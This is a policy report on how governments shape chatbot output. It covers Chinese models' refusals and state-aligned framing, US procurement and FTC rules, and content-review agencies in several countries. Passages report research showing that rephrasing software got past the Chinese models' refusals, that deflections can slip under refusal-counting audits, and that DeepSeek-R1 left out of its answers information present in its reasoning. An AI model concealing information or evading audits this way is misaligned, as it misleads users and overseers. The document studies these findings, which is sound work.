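Liu and colleagues tested whether chatbots treat political requests the way the censors treated posts. They wrote 216 first-person requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing one feature at a time. The setting was China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, and only the city names and the word for the government differed between these versions. The requests also varied in whether they sought help expressing an opinion or organising people, and in whether they supported or opposed the government.

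Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86% of the English requests about China, compared with 24% of otherwise identical requests about a foreign country and 29% of those about an invented one. Kimi, for instance, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels.

The distinction between complaining and organising also appeared in the Chinese models' responses, which refused 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. Even for activities that supported the government, refusals rose from 24% to 54% when the request involved mobilising others. The same change added only about eight percentage points for non-political activities, so organising alone wasn't the main trigger.

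The match with King, Pan and Roberts is incomplete, though. The models refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anybody, which is the kind of speech the censors had mostly left alone. The models could tell the difference. Asked in Chinese to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. (Doubao refused to classify many of the requests about organising in China.)

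Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse broadly because they are unsure of the rules and allowing too much is riskier for them than refusing too much. A chatbot company also gains nothing by helping a user write an angry post about a local land grab, whereas the state tolerates such complaints because officials may learn something from them.

Refusals can also often be bypassed. Software that automatically rephrased refused English requests got the Chinese models to help in 74.5% of cases, although Liu and colleagues consider these results preliminary. When they repeated the main experiment in Chinese, about 23% of the answers deflected the request without openly refusing it, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. If the CAC's testers count only explicit refusals, a model could stay within the 5% limit while evading far more than 5% of questions.

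### What DeepSeek thinks and what it answers

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for information that appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of articles censored in China, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each.

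Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. Four of those triggered the error message "Content Exists Risk", and the other eight returned a blank response. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning used words from the question but the final answer contained none of them. These cases were most common for legal institutions, politics and historical events, and absent for science and the environment. The researchers also fed R1's reasoning into a second DeepSeek model to see what answer it would lead to. R1's actual answers lacked words such as "transparency" and "oversight" more often than the second model's answers did.

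Counting keywords is a crude method, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words. The comparison group was also small. None of its 20 harmless topics showed suppression, but that would happen by chance about one time in ten even if the true rate there were also 11%. Still, some answers were plainly unrelated to the question, although the model's reasoning shows that it had understood what was asked. An audit that counted only blank replies and error messages would have missed most of the suppression.

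### Taiwan in two languages

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models in Chinese and English on ten questions about Taiwan, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?" All six Chinese models did badly. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek-R1 passed none in either language, and Qwen3 Max returned a server error for some questions. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English.

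Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass. The scores therefore measure agreement with one side of the dispute, and a model that set out both positions could fail. The lowest scores are still informative. Qwen3 Max called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China" in its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 made a similar claim in its reasoning.

Ko has weaker evidence for the paper's most striking claim, that Chinese models do worse in English because their developers deliberately aim propaganda at foreigners. Two of the six models scored the same in both languages, and a third, MiniMax, did slightly better in English. Only DeepSeek Chat's gap was statistically significant, at *p* = 0.046, and that figure depends on an approximation that works poorly here because only four questions had different results in the two languages. An exact version of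 the test gives 0.125, and ten questions are too few to establish a propaganda strategy.

### From refusing to reframing

When a model refuses to answer, the user can tell that something is missing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined a less visible kind of control in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. They showed politically sensitive photographs to nine models that can interpret images, seven of them Chinese, and also asked about some of the subjects by name. They collected 21,708 responses in Chinese and English.

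The researchers counted refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning answers that advance the Chinese government's version of events. One model described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a military parade. Another called a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational skills education and training center". Software that searches for refusals would not flag either answer.

Four of the models were successive releases in Alibaba's Qwen series:

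| Model | State-aligned framing | Explicit refusal | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 |

Refusals roughly halved from the first release to the last, while state-aligned framing rose nearly sevenfold. We would expect this from developers who must keep both refusals and forbidden content low. But the limit on refusals already existed in February 2024, before Alibaba released the first of these models, so a change in the rule can't explain the trend. Developers may have become better at meeting the existing requirement.

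Part of the rise may also have more innocent explanations. The newer models write about four times as much, so they have more chances to repeat an official phrase. They may also recognise more of the photographs, and a model can't misrepresent the Tiananmen protests if it identifies only a street with vehicles. The models differ in size too, and the last has a new design.

The labels are uncertain. An AI judge assigned them, and three human experts who checked 200 responses often disagreed about what counted as state-aligned. The human majority agreed with 86% of the judge's flags, but the judge missed more than half of the cases the humans found. The true rates are therefore probably higher than those in the table.

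### What comes from the rules and what comes from the data

The rights group Human Rights in China says in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* that political requirements are increasingly built into the design of Chinese AI systems. The standard confirms that these requirements exist, but it is harder to show that they cause a particular answer, because a model trained on Chinese text would pick up official views even without Article 4.

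An experiment from before the Interim Measures shows how this can happen. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia published under Chinese censorship, with the same kind of software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. In one task, the software classified headlines as positive or negative. One headline reported that Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The software trained on Wikipedia labelled it positive, as a human reader did, but the software trained on Baidu Baike labelled it negative, although nobody had given it a rule about democracy.

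The image study points to the same influence in current models. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to Chinese prompts, state-aligned framing rose from 7.1% to 18.7% in the Chinese models. It rose from 1.6% to 6.4% in the two non-Chinese models, one from the French company Mistral and one from Meta. The odds roughly tripled in the Chinese models and quadrupled in the other two. Neither Mistral nor Meta has to train its models to satisfy the CAC, so the language effect most likely comes from the Chinese text that all these models learned from.

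The remaining difference, between Chinese and other models within each language, could come from rules, a different mix of training data or a company's own caution. The gap was widest on politically sensitive pictures, where the Chinese models gave state-aligned answers 18.4% of the time and the others 5.9%. On harmless pictures, such as the standard portrait of Mao, the figures were 3.5% and 0.4%. This makes a general difference in quality an unlikely explanation. However, a second AI judge found a much smaller contrast, and the comparison between groups is fragile because it includes only two non-Chinese models.

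Some behaviour is hard to attribute to training data. A text corpus doesn't produce the message "Content Exists Risk", or a server error when someone asks whether Taiwan is a country, so someone must have installed a filter. The refusals to help organise pro-government rallies also look more like the result of deliberate training by a developer. China's state media publish many enthusiastic reports about patriotic gatherings, so a model that had only learned from them should help organise one.

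That is an inference, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern they found. Their experiment shows that the word "Beijing" changes the answer, but not which stage of development produced this behavior. American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, though no Chinese rule requires them to. Developers everywhere seem to adapt to the audience they know best. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in six languages and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to each company's domestic audience.

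The standard also covers training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A foreign newspaper's archive could fail because one article in fifteen harms China's image, which would exclude the other fourteen from training as well. A one-sided answer from the model would then come directly from its training data, which the regulation had shaped.

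Comparing the versions of a model that one developer offers inside and outside China would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the training data, because the Interim Measures cover only the domestic service. If both versions had the same training data and only the domestic one refused to help with a petition in Beijing, the rules would be the obvious explanation.

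## United States: purchase terms, consumer law and informal pressure

Unlike Chinese developers, American developers don't have to test how their chatbots handle political questions before releasing them, and no federal agency has a general power to order a chatbot's answers removed. The government influences models as a large customer, as a consumer protection regulator, and through officials' letters and phone calls. Since June 2026 it has also influenced when the most capable models are released, but that concerns security, not the views a model expresses.

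### What federal agencies may buy

In February 2024, Google's Gemini responded to requests for pictures of historical figures with popes, Vikings and American Founding Fathers of the wrong race or sex. Google had tuned the model to depict a range of people but had not accounted for historical subjects. President Donald Trump cited the pictures, without naming Google, in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which he signed on July 23, 2025. He also cited a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races.

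The order tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** The model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

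The order's list of objectionable ideas sounds one-sided, although its principles do not. The list consists of "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A model that quietly promoted nationalism would also violate the neutrality principle, but a vendor who reads the list will know which violations officials are looking for.

The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), directs agencies to request four things from every vendor: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. Most large developers already publish nearly all of this.

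An agency that plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public, can also request the model's system instructions, an account of its filters, and the results of any tests for political bias. It can ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which would include China's Article 4, the EU's Digital Services Act, and any law passed by an American state. Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

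Contracts must make compliance with the principles a condition of payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. The rules exempt national security systems and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. They lapse after two years unless the budget office extends them.

### How a contract clause measures neutrality

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, contains a contract clause on political neutrality. A model's answers must not promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user explicitly requests a particular perspective. The clause is more balanced than the president's order because it doesn't name any ideas. It also binds subcontractors at every level, although the contractors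 who run the department's national laboratories are exempt for now.

The contractor must test for bias, including with "prompt pairs" where feasible. The tester sends the same request twice with one political detail reversed, such as a request for a speech praising a Republican senator and then a Democratic one, and compares the tone and length of the answers and how far the system complied with each request. If the department finds a material violation, it gives the contractor written notice and a set period to fix the problem. The department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the failure in the contractor's performance history only if the contractor doesn't fix the problem in that period.

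The clause doesn't say how large a difference counts as bias. This matters because a model's answers vary at random. Suppose an agency tests 20 political topics, and a perfectly even-handed model has a 5% chance of looking biased on each one. If the results are independent, the chance that it looks biased on at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An official who wanted to find bias would therefore usually find some. The Energy Department's clause offers some protection because it refers to "systematic" bias, which a single odd result would not show.

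The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the government, has proposed stricter terms. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use a model for any lawful purpose. The law firm Baker Botts points out that it would also have barred a model from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Under that rule, a vendor could not have enforced its own ban on, say, drafting propaganda.

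GSA dropped both provisions in June 2026, after heavy criticism from industry, but it strengthened the neutrality clause (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Contractors would have to "ensure" that the model complies, whereas the first draft required only commercial efforts. The government could test the model at any time, without notice, using undisclosed questions. It would have to reveal its method only if it used the results against the contractor. The contractor might also have to pay part of the cost of replacing the model.

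The advantage of secret questions is that a developer can't train its model to pass them. In China, companies write their own question banks, which makes the test much easier to game. But a contractor who doesn't know the questions, the scoring or the pass mark has to guess what the government considers neutral, and will probably guess cautiously. Publishing the scoring method while keeping the questions secret would solve most of this problem. GSA could still make that change, because it published the clause as a draft for comment before deciding on further action (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)).

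These rules don't necessarily change what the public sees. A vendor can give a federal agency its own system instructions and filters without retraining the model, and the budget office says agencies may ask about these controls. The public version is more likely to be affected if neutrality depends on training, because training a separate model for the government is expensive.

The government can also punish a vendor for the terms the vendor seeks. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a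 different law. The dispute concerned uses of the model rather than its political answers, but other vendors have seen that disagreeing with the Pentagon can lead to such a designation.

### Testing Chinese models for Beijing's positions

American officials have also tested foreign models. In July 2025, Reuters reported that the State and Commerce departments had been questioning Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek in English and Chinese. Officials scored whether the models engaged with each question and how closely the answers followed Beijing's positions. In its AI Action Plan that month, the administration asked the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to research and, where appropriate, publish such evaluations.

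The center's evaluation of DeepSeek, published that autumn, found that the company's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models used for comparison. This finding fits the academic studies of Chinese models.

Still, a government in open competition with China ran the test, and its own staff decided which narratives were misleading. The Action Plan did not ask for a similar test of how far American models follow the US government's positions.

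### The theory of "suppression of accuracy"

Purchasing rules apply only to companies that want federal customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can regulate the rest through Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. On July 1, 2026, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025 (FTC, 2026).

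Under existing law, a company deceives consumers if it makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter important to their decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out how the FTC would apply this to a chatbot:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or by implication, that their models try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose.
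2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect this.
3. A developer who deliberately steers the model towards some other goal without disclosing it defeats that expectation.

The FTC's example is a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". Ordinary hallucinations don't count as deception because they come from the technology's limits, but lying about how often they happen could. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its goals prominently and persistently enough to change what users expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough.

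The theory is sound in the simplest case. If a company advertises a neutral model but has secretly trained it to favour one party, it has misled its customers, and it shouldn't matter that the product is a chatbot. Sayyed (2026), who filed comments on the proposal, agrees that AI products are not exempt from Section 5. He cites earlier cases such as the one against DoNotPay, which marketed a "robot lawyer". But those cases involved specific claims that the FTC could check. "Our model is accurate" is much vaguer, and the FTC wants to treat the whole industry's marketing as implying it.

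The FTC's examples also include changing a model's output in response to political or public pressure, according to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington. By that logic, a company that quietly adjusted its chatbot to please a senator or the White House would also be deceiving its users, though only an unusually independent commission would bring that case.

### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring AI companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", for instance in decisions about jobs, housing or loans. The law covered outputs that disadvantaged a group, even unintentionally. The legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the original rules were already gone when the FTC made Colorado its main example.

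The FTC objects to the replacement law too, because it may make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers. A developer worried about lawsuits might alter its model's answers, which the FTC considers deceptive if users don't know about it. According to the summary in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a developer's wish to obey a state law would be no defence. The FTC adds that federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

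This last step doesn't follow from the others. If a prominent disclosure removes the deception, a developer can comply with both Colorado's law and the federal one by adjusting its model and telling users about the change. Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC might reply that Colorado's law is an obstacle to the federal one because it encourages changes that are hard to disclose fully. That argument is weaker than the claim that the state requires companies to deceive people.

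"Accuracy" is also ambiguous in these cases. If a firm used to turn down qualified women, a model trained to rank applicants from its past hiring may accurately predict those decisions but will be inaccurate about who would do the job well. Correcting the model makes it less faithful to the data but more useful to an employer who wants good staff. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of falsely treating every attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy. The FTC has a better case where a developer changes a correct factual answer, as with Gemini's historically inaccurate pictures of the Founding Fathers.

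### What the critics filed

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. So did the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) in a joint comment.

The joint comment's main technical point is that a model has no original, unaltered state that the developer could return it to. After its first training, a language model often can't answer a question properly, and the later training that fixes this depends on human judgment. Individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups compare calling a whole chatbot "accurate" to calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

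They then ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that newspapers have promised to report the truth, so any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection. The groups also warn that a future commission could use the same power to control model output on climate science or vaccines, and they promise to oppose that too.

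The FTC offers little evidence of what consumers expect from chatbots. According to the joint comment, its draft cites no survey, study or complaint data on the subject. The draft does quote xAI advertising Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers" and Anthropic advertising Claude as safe, accurate and secure. The groups argue that these are different promises, made openly to attract different customers. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress cut back its powers after an outcry, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026).

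The critics would instead require factual disclosures, such as the model's system instructions or its sources of training data. The "woke AI" order already lets vendors meet its transparency requirement partly by disclosing system instructions. Disclosing them is a better remedy than asking a company to admit to an ideology, because the instructions already exist and nobody has to agree on what counts as bias. But the instructions would not reveal preferences a developer built in through training.

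The comment period closed on July 31, and Digital Policy Alert (2026), a policy tracker, still lists the FTC's statement as a proposal. Even a final version would not have the force of law, so the FTC would have to persuade a court in a particular case. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that the warning extends to training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers. Developers may not want to risk a lawsuit, and could weaken such safeguards even if the FTC never files a complaint.

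### Pressure under Biden

In early 2021, White House officials repeatedly asked Facebook what it was doing about posts that discouraged vaccination, and complained, sometimes angrily, about particular posts. Facebook told them that a video by the television host Tucker Carlson did not break its rules, but that it had halved the video's distribution for a week. That July, President Joe Biden said of the platforms, "They're killing people." Days later, a White House spokeswoman said that the administration was reviewing the platforms' legal protection for users' content.

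Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued, and in 2023 a federal judge barred many officials from urging platforms to remove lawful speech. An appeals court narrowed the ban but agreed that some officials had probably violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the ban in *Murthy v. Missouri* by six votes to three.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that the plaintiffs had no standing, meaning that they had not shown the kind of injury that lets someone sue. The majority therefore didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The plaintiffs had to connect a particular official's pressure to a particular platform's decision about their own posts, and show that it was likely to happen again. Platforms had begun restricting vaccine misinformation before many of their contacts with officials, and had their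 own reasons for doing so. By the time of the lawsuit, the pressure had mostly stopped.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, considered the pressure on Facebook plainly coercive and thought that one plaintiff, a health activist named Jill Hines, had shown enough. Two months later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress that the administration's pressure had been wrong but that the decisions to remove content had been Facebook's own, so both sides can cite his letter. Officials are entitled to tell a company that it is spreading dangerous falsehoods during a pandemic, but doing so is harder to defend while their colleagues are discussing removing the company's legal protection.

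In December 2024, a report by the House Judiciary Committee's Republican majority made a similar complaint about AI, accusing the Biden administration of trying to control it in order to suppress speech. Part of the evidence was a set of public, voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023, including one to prioritise research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. A company might well have taken this as a hint about its chatbot's answers. But a promise to do research is much less specific than a complaint about Carlson's video, and it would be difficult to trace any particular answer to it.

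### Pressure under Trump

The Trump administration promised to end such practices, but courts and critics have accused it of the same thing. The clearest online example is the removal of the Chicago Facebook group and the Eyes Up app.

In September 2025, Brendan Carr, who chairs the federal broadcasting regulator, criticised remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. He said companies could deal with the matter "the easy way or the hard way" and mentioned broadcasters' licences. ABC suspended Kimmel's show the same day and brought it back the following week. Carr denied threatening anyone. Two large owners of local stations had also refused to air the show. As with Facebook, the official pressure is on record, but how much it influenced the company's decision is disputed.

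State and congressional politicians have put similar pressure on chatbot companies. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because several chatbots had ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey, whose office had led the case against Biden's officials, called this misleading and suggested that it might violate Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded internal records on how the companies shaped their chatbots' answers and questioned whether the companies deserved their legal protection for online content.

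There is no correct order in which to rank presidents on antisemitism, so it is hard to see how a ranking could defraud a consumer. The complaint also covered Microsoft, although its chatbot had reportedly refused to rank the presidents. A developer who read the letters could conclude that even refusing was unsafe and that only a different ranking would satisfy Bailey. He would have had a stronger case with evidence that a company had instructed its model to disparage Trump, but he was still asking for the records that might show this.

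Senator Blackburn had much better grounds for her complaint about Google's Gemma, which had made a false accusation and supported it with invented news links. She raised the complaint at a hearing about the Biden administration's pressure on technology companies. In a letter to Google's chief executive, she also alleged a pattern of bias against conservatives, which one false story can't establish. Google replied that Gemma was meant for developers, not for consumers asking factual questions, and kept it available to developers.

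A single senator cannot order a product withdrawn, and a person defamed by a chatbot can sue. But a lawsuit takes years, and Google had little to gain from defending a minor product whose output had smeared a member of the committee questioning the company. Google's response may have been sensible even without a threat.

After *Murthy*, people who lose information in this way will struggle to challenge it in court. The National Rifle Association won *NRA v. Vullo* in the Supreme Court a month before *Murthy*, but it did not get damages. In 2025 an appeals court held that the New York regulator it had sued was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

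### Security checks before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or support cyberattacks. It also directs them to create a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) describes how developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order explicitly does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

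Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models altogether, and restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary programme was really an involuntary system of pre-approval. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, called it a de facto licensing system.

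The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it, which makes the framework difficult to judge against *Freedman*. The 30-day period resembles the short, fixed time for a decision that *Freedman* requires, but outsiders can't see what a developer has to prove or how it could appeal.

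This is a check on dangerous abilities. A model's result on a test of hacking skill doesn't depend on what it says about presidents or Taiwan, and a government has good reason to test models for this skill before criminals can use them. The test itself may also have to stay secret because its questions could help attackers, but neither reason justifies keeping the procedure secret.

The absence of published rules also gives officials leverage they could use for other purposes. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" made through case-by-case interventions, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) considers broad executive discretion typical of how this administration governs. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a suspicion that the action against Anthropic was retaliation for its dispute with the Pentagon. That is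 speculation, and the government's stated concern was security. But a company that needs approval for its next model has more reason to accommodate an official who complains about its current one.

### Is a chatbot's answer speech?

The government's power to control AI output depends partly on whether the First Amendment protects that output. The most relevant Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts, because legislators thought the platforms were biased against conservatives. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that the government may not interfere just to produce what it considers a better balance of views.

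The three groups argue in their joint comment to the FTC that if choosing among other people's posts is expression, then so is deciding how a model should answer. They add that the Supreme Court has protected video games, whose output also depends on what the user does. On this view, the FTC can punish a false advertisement for a chatbot but can't regulate the opinions in the chatbot's answers. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, takes the more qualified position that only some uses of AI involve protected speech or editing. Protection would cover a model that writes an essay but not one that sets an insurance premium.

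Serious arguments support weaker free speech protection for AI output. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a model's outputs are not its developer's speech, because the developer neither chooses the words nor knows what they will be, and often doesn't want to convey them. He adds that the model has no constitutional rights of its own. In *Moody*, Barrett questioned whether a company that leaves decisions about posts to an AI has itself made an expressive choice. In a Florida case, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, the maker of a companion chatbot, and the company sought dismissal on free speech grounds. In May 2025, a federal judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's words were speech. The case later settled.

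These arguments are strongest for answers that nobody planned. They are much weaker when the government objects to a developer's deliberate choice, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes or to give "unfiltered" answers. Any evidence the FTC presents that a company deliberately steered its model towards an ideology also makes the output look more like the company's own expression.

Purchasing is different, and the joint comment concedes that the "woke AI" order may well be permissible for models the government buys. But the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the government could not make groups receiving money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy opposing prostitution. By the same reasoning, an agency probably could not require a vendor to make its consumer chatbot neutral as a condition of selling to the government.

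Users have rights too, and these may matter most if the chatbot itself has none. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back "communist political propaganda" from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. One of the publications was the *Peking Review*, a Chinese government magazine. The Court ruled to protect the Americans who wanted to read it, without relying on any right of the Chinese publisher. Somebody who wants to read a biased chatbot's ranking of presidents could make the same argument, although the magazine, unlike the ranking, expressed the views of people.

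## What the agencies' records have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six countries with a content review agency, so it omits the United States. Volumes are for the latest year with a usable count.

| | South Korea | India | Turkey | Australia | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | Nine headings of illegal content, plus "sound communications ethics" | A short list of security grounds, or any Indian statute | A list of crimes, public order, privacy | Four tests for four kinds of harm | Terrorism and child abuse; since 2025 also torture and drug sales | Broad political bans, plus "unhealthy" content |
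| Who decides | Appointed commission | Committee of officials, or one authorised officer | Telecoms regulator or a single judge | Commissioner's staff | Police unit | Mostly platforms, supervised by the CAC |
| Yearly volume per million people | 4,270 sites or pages blocked | 77 items in 2024–25; about 490 web addresses at the 2026 pace | 2,700 domains | 10 notices and requests, adult abuse only | 1,280 orders | No total |
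| Share of formal orders | None when Park was writing | Perhaps 7% in 2024–25 | Nearly all known blocks | 2% in 2024–25, 10% in late 2025 (adult abuse) | Unknown, because nobody counts referrals | Unknown |
| Notice to the author | Rare | Required on one route only, with reasons kept secret | Often late or missing | None before removal | From the platform, with reasons | Often no official order to show |
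| Independent review | Courts, afterwards | Courts, afterwards | Judge within days, usually hearing one side | Tribunal decides afresh | Overseer sees every order; court has 72 hours | None independent of the party |
| Known reversals | Choi's articles; the 2002 ruling | 2015 ruling narrowed the notices | Wikipedia; Article 9 | Elston; Baumgarten | Indymedia; the Avia law | None known |
| Published data | Totals by category, no list of sites | Occasional totals | None; İFÖD counts instead | Yearly counts, including informal requests | Overseer's yearly report | Campaign totals |

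Nobody should rank the countries by volume, because each agency counts something different. India alone could go almost anywhere on the scale. Blocks under Section 69A came to about 6 per million people in 2023, while Meta's restrictions in early 2026 ran at a yearly rate of about 7,450 per million. (The 7% in the table is also rough, since it assumes that the Section 69A committee kept up its 2023 pace.)

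One item can also be much bigger than another. Of the roughly 41,400 items that Meta restricted in India in late 2025, 935 were single comments and about 7,000 were whole profiles, accounts, pages or groups, according to Singh.

The numbers of requests and items diverge even further. *Government Takedown Demands*, from Automattic, the company that owns Tumblr and WordPress.com, covers the first half of 2025. Russia sent 97 requests (57% of the total) naming 79 sites (2%), while South Korea sent 24 requests (14%) naming 3,510 sites (87%). Either country could rank as the worst offender, depending on which count is used.

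The counts are more useful for following one agency over time, provided it doesn't change what it counts.

### Five patterns and their exceptions

Officials seem to request more removals when requests take little work. In India, the notices that a single officer can send covered 111,185 items in a year, about twelve times the committee's yearly pace in 2023, and the number has grown several-fold since. In South Korea, the commission's team for digital sex crimes reviewed 68,172 cases over three years and acted on 67,939 of them, or 99.7%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Heo Eun-ah*. That rate may well be right for such material, but it also means that turning a complaint into a request took very little work.

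Turkey's regulator issues many formal orders because most of them don't need a judge. The work a decision takes depends on the procedure behind it, whatever the law calls it. Australia is a clearer exception to the pattern that agencies act more often when acting takes less work. Its regulator sent only about one informal request for every 17 complaints about adult abuse in 2024–25, even though an alert through a platform's portal takes minutes.

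The volume of blocking also depends on how much there is to block. Turkey's total fell by 26% in 2025, although blocking had not become any harder. The football federation's blocks dropped from 50,120 to 16,821, and the regulator's gambling blocks dropped from about 221,000 to 137,600. İFÖD does not think controls have eased, since the regulator's share of all blocks rose from 82% to 84.6%.

Informal routes also often displace formal ones. The Korean commission never used its formal route in the period Park studied, Indian officials moved from committee orders to notices, and Australia's regulator preferred requests until a tribunal treated one as an order. In Turkey, by contrast, when Article 9 lapsed, people who wanted news stories blocked or removed turned to other formal powers, including ordinary civil courts. In 2025, courts in four cities issued injunctions blocking hundreds of web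 addresses without hearing the publishers. Appeal courts in Antalya and Istanbul have shown that they can restrain this practice, but İFÖD notes that an appeal takes weeks or months, and the stories stay blocked in the meantime.

French police sent far more terrorism orders under the older national law than under the EU regulation, which provided faster court review. They may have had other reasons, but the choice fits a broader version of the claim, that officials take whichever route, formal or informal, involves the least procedure.

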